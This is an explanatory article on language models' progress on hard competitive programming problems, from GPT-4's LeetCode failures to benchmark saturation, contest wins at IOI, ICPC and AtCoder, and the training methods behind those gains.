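*Comparing Software Developers with ChatGPT* (2023) describes a clear example from a LeetCode contest. The hard problem *Make Array Empty* starts with a list of different numbers. Each step removes the first number if it is the smallest left and otherwise moves it to the back. The program must count the steps needed to empty the list. GPT-4's solution took time proportional to the square of the list's length, as simulating every step would. It passed 505 of the 514 tests, and LeetCode rejected it. As with *Count of Smaller Numbers After Self*, a programmer has to find a way to count the steps without performing them.

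Failures of this kind were also the hardest to fix. When Hou and Ji passed the error messages back to GPT-4, it eventually solved more than 60% of the easy and medium problems it had failed at first, but little more than 20% of the hard ones, even with the code interpreter.

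## How do later models do on hard problems?

The best models now solve almost all hard LeetCode problems. GPT-4o, OpenAI's main model from May 2024, did little better on them than GPT-4 had. The first large gain came with reasoning models, which work through a long chain of intermediate steps before they answer.

### LeetCode scores in 2025

Xia and colleagues gave six models one attempt at each of 256 LeetCode problems published after 1 July 2024. Judging by their percentages, 54 of the problems were easy, 116 medium and 86 hard. The GPT-4 row in the table is only a rough baseline, because OpenAI used different problems and did not say how many attempts it allowed.

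| Model | Reasoning model | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (OpenAI's test, 2023) | No | 76% | 26% | 7% |
| Qwen2.5-Max | No | 74% | 25% | 10% |
| GPT-4o | No | 81% | 33% | 10% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | No | 78% | 32% | 14% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, thinking mode off | No | 87% | 54% | 23% |
| QwQ-Plus | Yes | 93% | 63% | 24% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Yes | 94% | 69% | 42% |

The most useful comparison is between V3 and R1, which the Chinese company DeepSeek built from the same base model. DeepSeek trained R1 to reason at length. V3 solved 12 of the 86 hard problems and R1 solved 36. R1's odds of success were about 4.9 times V3's on easy problems, 4.7 times on medium and 4.4 times on hard. The easy figure is rough, since R1 failed only three easy problems. Still, the gain in odds was nearly equal at every level, as the Rasch model predicts when two solvers differ only in ability. This counts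 against the idea that hard problems require something language models cannot acquire.

The results by topic also show that R1 improved on V3 most where a solver has to find a method, which the skeptics of 2023 thought language models could not do. In dynamic programming, the programmer has to find a way to split the problem into smaller ones whose answers can be reused. R1 solved 70% of those problems and V3 only 16%. In simulation problems, the program mostly carries out steps that the problem statement spells out, and R1 barely improved on V3 (63% against 58%).

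Not every reasoning model made that jump. QwQ-Plus solved 21 hard problems, one more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet managed with its thinking mode off.

Xia and colleagues wrote their own tests and warn that these lack very complex inputs. Some programs too slow for LeetCode may therefore have passed, which would inflate the hard scores most. Svetkin (2025), in *Testing LLMs on Solving Leetcode Problems in 2025*, avoided this by submitting the programs to LeetCode. Svetkin used 33 easy, 33 medium and 33 hard problems, most likely published from November 2024 onwards. Each model wrote one Python program per problem and got no feedback.

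All the models with reasoning switched on clearly outperformed their basic counterparts, and some solved a sizeable share of the hard problems. In a similar test by Svetkin a year earlier, models could not solve the hardest new problems. OpenAI's small reasoning model o3-mini came first, ahead of the larger and more expensive o1. The training data of both ended in October 2023, about a year before the oldest of these problems appeared, so memorization is unlikely to explain their success.

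### From hard to saturated

LiveCodeBench, a benchmark by Jain and colleagues, makes later progress easier to follow. It collects problems from LeetCode's contests and from the beginner rounds of AtCoder, a Japanese contest site, plus a handful from Codeforces. Each problem is dated, so testers can use only those published after a model's training cutoff. The benchmark leaves out AtCoder's advanced rounds and the hardest problems in its beginner rounds, because the models of the time would have failed nearly all of them.

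On problems from September 2023 to May 2024, a June 2023 version of GPT-4 solved 78% of the easy ones, 21% of the medium ones and 2% of the hard ones. These rates are close to those OpenAI had reported for LeetCode alone.

By 2026, Jain and colleagues' benchmark was no longer useful for comparing strong models. Vals AI, a company that tests models, has stopped running it on new releases. In Vals AI's final ranking, from September 2026, Claude Fable 5.1 led with 90.5% across all difficulty levels, 70 other entries scored above 80%, and GPT-4o scored 43%. Vals AI's set includes problems from as far back as May 2023, so newer models may have been trained on many of them.

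*BenchEvolver* (2026) counted 57 of 80 hard problems in version 6, the newest part of LiveCodeBench, as saturated for GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. These models solved the 57 problems too reliably for them to tell strong models apart. The paper counted a problem as saturated if it fell into one of the two lowest levels of a difficulty scale based on how often the models solve it, but does not give the pass rate that marks the boundary. In a separate experiment with a smaller model, it counted a problem as saturated only if the model solved it in all five attempts.

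*BenchEvolver* was designed mainly to turn saturated problems into harder ones. A language model first changes the solution so that the old method no longer works, then writes a new problem to fit. One of the original problems gives a list of numbers and a permitted range for each position. The program must count the lists that stay within those ranges and have the same differences between neighbors as the original. For the list 1, 2, 3, 4 and the ranges 1–2, 2–3, 3–4 and 4–5, the answer is 2. Every valid list is the original with the same constant added to every number, so the program only has to count the constants that fit all the ranges.

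The harder version replaces subtraction with XOR, which compares two numbers digit by digit in binary. The starting values that fit no longer form one unbroken range, so the shortcut fails.

GPT-5.5 solved 97% of the original hard problems that the researchers successfully rewrote, but only 62% of the rewritten versions. Neither figure is typical of hard problems in general, because the originals were ones that strong models already solved, and the researchers kept a new version only if it was harder for GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. GPT-5.5 also ran at medium reasoning effort with a ten-minute limit. Even so, the 35-point drop shows that a problem can become much harder for a strong model when a familiar shortcut stops working.

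### The hardest contests

*LiveCodeBench Pro*, a benchmark from June 2025, covers the harder problems that LiveCodeBench leaves out. Its problems come from Codeforces, the International Collegiate Programming Contest (ICPC), and the International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI) for school students. Without external tools, the best model solved 53% of the medium problems in one attempt and none of the hard ones. Olympiad medalists reviewed the failed programs line by line and found that models did well when most of the work was writing the code, but struggled with subtle algorithmic reasoning and with problems that split into many cases.

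Little more than a year later, AI systems had beaten the top human competitors in three major contests.

| Contest | AI system | AI result | Best human result |
|---|---|---|---|
| IOI 2024 | OpenAI | 49th percentile | First place |
| IOI 2025 | OpenAI | Behind 5 of 330 contestants | First place |
| ICPC World Finals 2025 | OpenAI | 12 of 12 problems | 11 of 12 |
| ICPC World Finals 2025 | Google's Gemini 2.5 Deep Think | 10 of 12 problems | 11 of 12 |
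| AtCoder World Tour Finals 2026 | OpenAI | 8,300 points | 4,300 points |
| IOI 2026 | Nvidia's Nemotron | 535.4 of 600 points | 498.27 points |

At the ICPC finals, OpenAI solved 11 of the 12 problems on the first submission and needed nine submissions for the hardest, according to a company statement in VentureBeat's *Google and OpenAI's coding wins at university competition show enterprise AI*. Google DeepMind (2025) reported that Gemini solved ten problems, which would have placed it second among the university teams.

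The AtCoder final was a tougher test of the weakness that the medalists had described, because its problems require a lot of thought and relatively little code. The Decoder's *OpenAI's AI beats every human at AtCoder, a top competitive programming contest* (2026) describes the match, which was part of an event that OpenAI sponsored. After two hours, OpenAI's system had made several failed attempts at two of the five problems. It solved one after about three hours and the other near the end. The human finalists all failed to solve that last problem and one of the three that the system had solved quickly.

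Psyho, a competitive programmer who followed the match, said AI was past the stage where it either found a solution quickly or was completely helpless. GPT-4 was much closer to that stage in 2023, when error messages and retries helped it fix few of its failures on hard problems.

*Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions* (Ginsburg, 2026) describes the Nemotron system that attempted the International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI) problems in August 2026. The system had the same limits on time, internet access and submissions as the contestants. Xu Qiwen of China had the top human score (Global Times, *China tops medal table at International Olympiad in Informatics*, 2026).

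Publicly available models have since done better. In Vals AI's *IOI* (2026), GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon got full marks on all 18 problems, and Claude Fable 5.1 scored 91%. The problems come from three olympiads, including the one in 2026, whose problems appeared only after the companies had trained these models. The ranking of 19 November does not include the newer GPT-6.2 Astra or Claude Fable 5.2. Each model could write and run its own tests, but received its score only after it had finished. GPT-6 Astra took about half an hour per problem and cost about $6.50 for each.

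### What changed

Much of the improvement comes from reinforcement learning, in which a model practices on problems and an automatic check scores its attempts. Programming puzzles suit this well, because a computer can run each program against tests without a person reading it. *BenchEvolver* describes a small example with gpt-oss-20b, a reasoning model that anyone can download:

1. The model writes 16 solutions to each of 64 problems.
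2. A computer runs the programs. A program that passes every test earns a reward of 1, and one that fails any test earns 0. An answer without code earns −0.1.
3. The training method compares each reward with the average for the same problem. It then adjusts the model to make the better answers, including the reasoning that led to them, more likely.

For attempt $i$ with reward $r_i$, the size and direction of the adjustment depend on

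$$A_i = r_i - \frac{1}{16}\sum_{j=1}^{16} r_j$$

If 4 of the 16 programs pass, the average is 0.25, so each success gets +0.75 and each failure gets −0.25. If all 16 pass, or all 16 fail with a reward of 0, every value is zero and the model learns nothing from that problem. Practice problems are therefore useful when the model solves them only some of the time.

Training on 880 older LiveCodeBench problems raised gpt-oss-20b's score on the 80 hard version 6 problems from 40.0% to 45.1%. Adding 586 harder variants raised it to 48.7%. These are the best scores reached at any point during training, so they slightly overstate the model's performance.

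Models also do better when they reason longer before answering. When Vals AI ran the problems by Jain and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 75% with its thinking mode off and 84% with it on, but wrote about nine times as much text with it on. Reasoning raised the score of xAI's Grok 4 Fast from 46% to 79%.

A third source of gains is making many attempts and choosing among them. A contestant cannot submit endlessly, so the system needs a way to identify a good program.

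Ginsburg reports how much training and repeated attempts each contributed to scores on the 2025 IOI problems. The smaller Nemotron model started at 130 points and reached 291 after training on worked examples and then reinforcement learning. Repeatedly generating, evaluating and refining varied solutions raised its score to 468, above the gold-medal threshold of 438.3. The larger model scored 502 without reinforcement learning in its contest training, so a high score does not require reinforcement learning at that stage.

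Running code gives a model some of the feedback that such procedures need. Willison (2025) noted that OpenAI's models could run code at the 2025 ICPC finals, though they had no internet access. Stronger models also seem to make better use of feedback. When Jain and colleagues showed models the error from a failed program and let them fix the code, GPT-4's score on hard problems rose only from 2.3% to 2.4%, while GPT-4o's rose from 4.2% to 8.2%.

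### What these problems leave out

The tests omit some kinds of LeetCode problems. Svetkin excluded problems with images or links and those that require several functions. Jain and colleagues excluded problems with more than one correct answer, because these can't be graded by comparing outputs.

Other programming problems are too large to solve exactly, so AtCoder's heuristic contests rank programs by the quality of the solutions they find. An OpenAI system came second in the 2025 final after ten hours of work. It lost an early lead to Psyho, according to The Decoder.

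Scientific programming requires knowledge of the subject as well as of algorithms, but recent models have little trouble with short tasks of this kind. *BenchEvolver* found that 28 of 30 self-contained problems from SciCode, a benchmark of research code, were saturated for GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. One problem is to write a function that simulates a pendulum. The harder version is to write a program that infers the unknown starting state and physical parameters from a few observations.

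All of these tasks have a precise description and an automatic score, unlike much everyday software work. Svetkin decided against using SWE-bench, which takes its tasks from problems reported in real software projects, because it tests much more than the ability to solve algorithmic puzzles.
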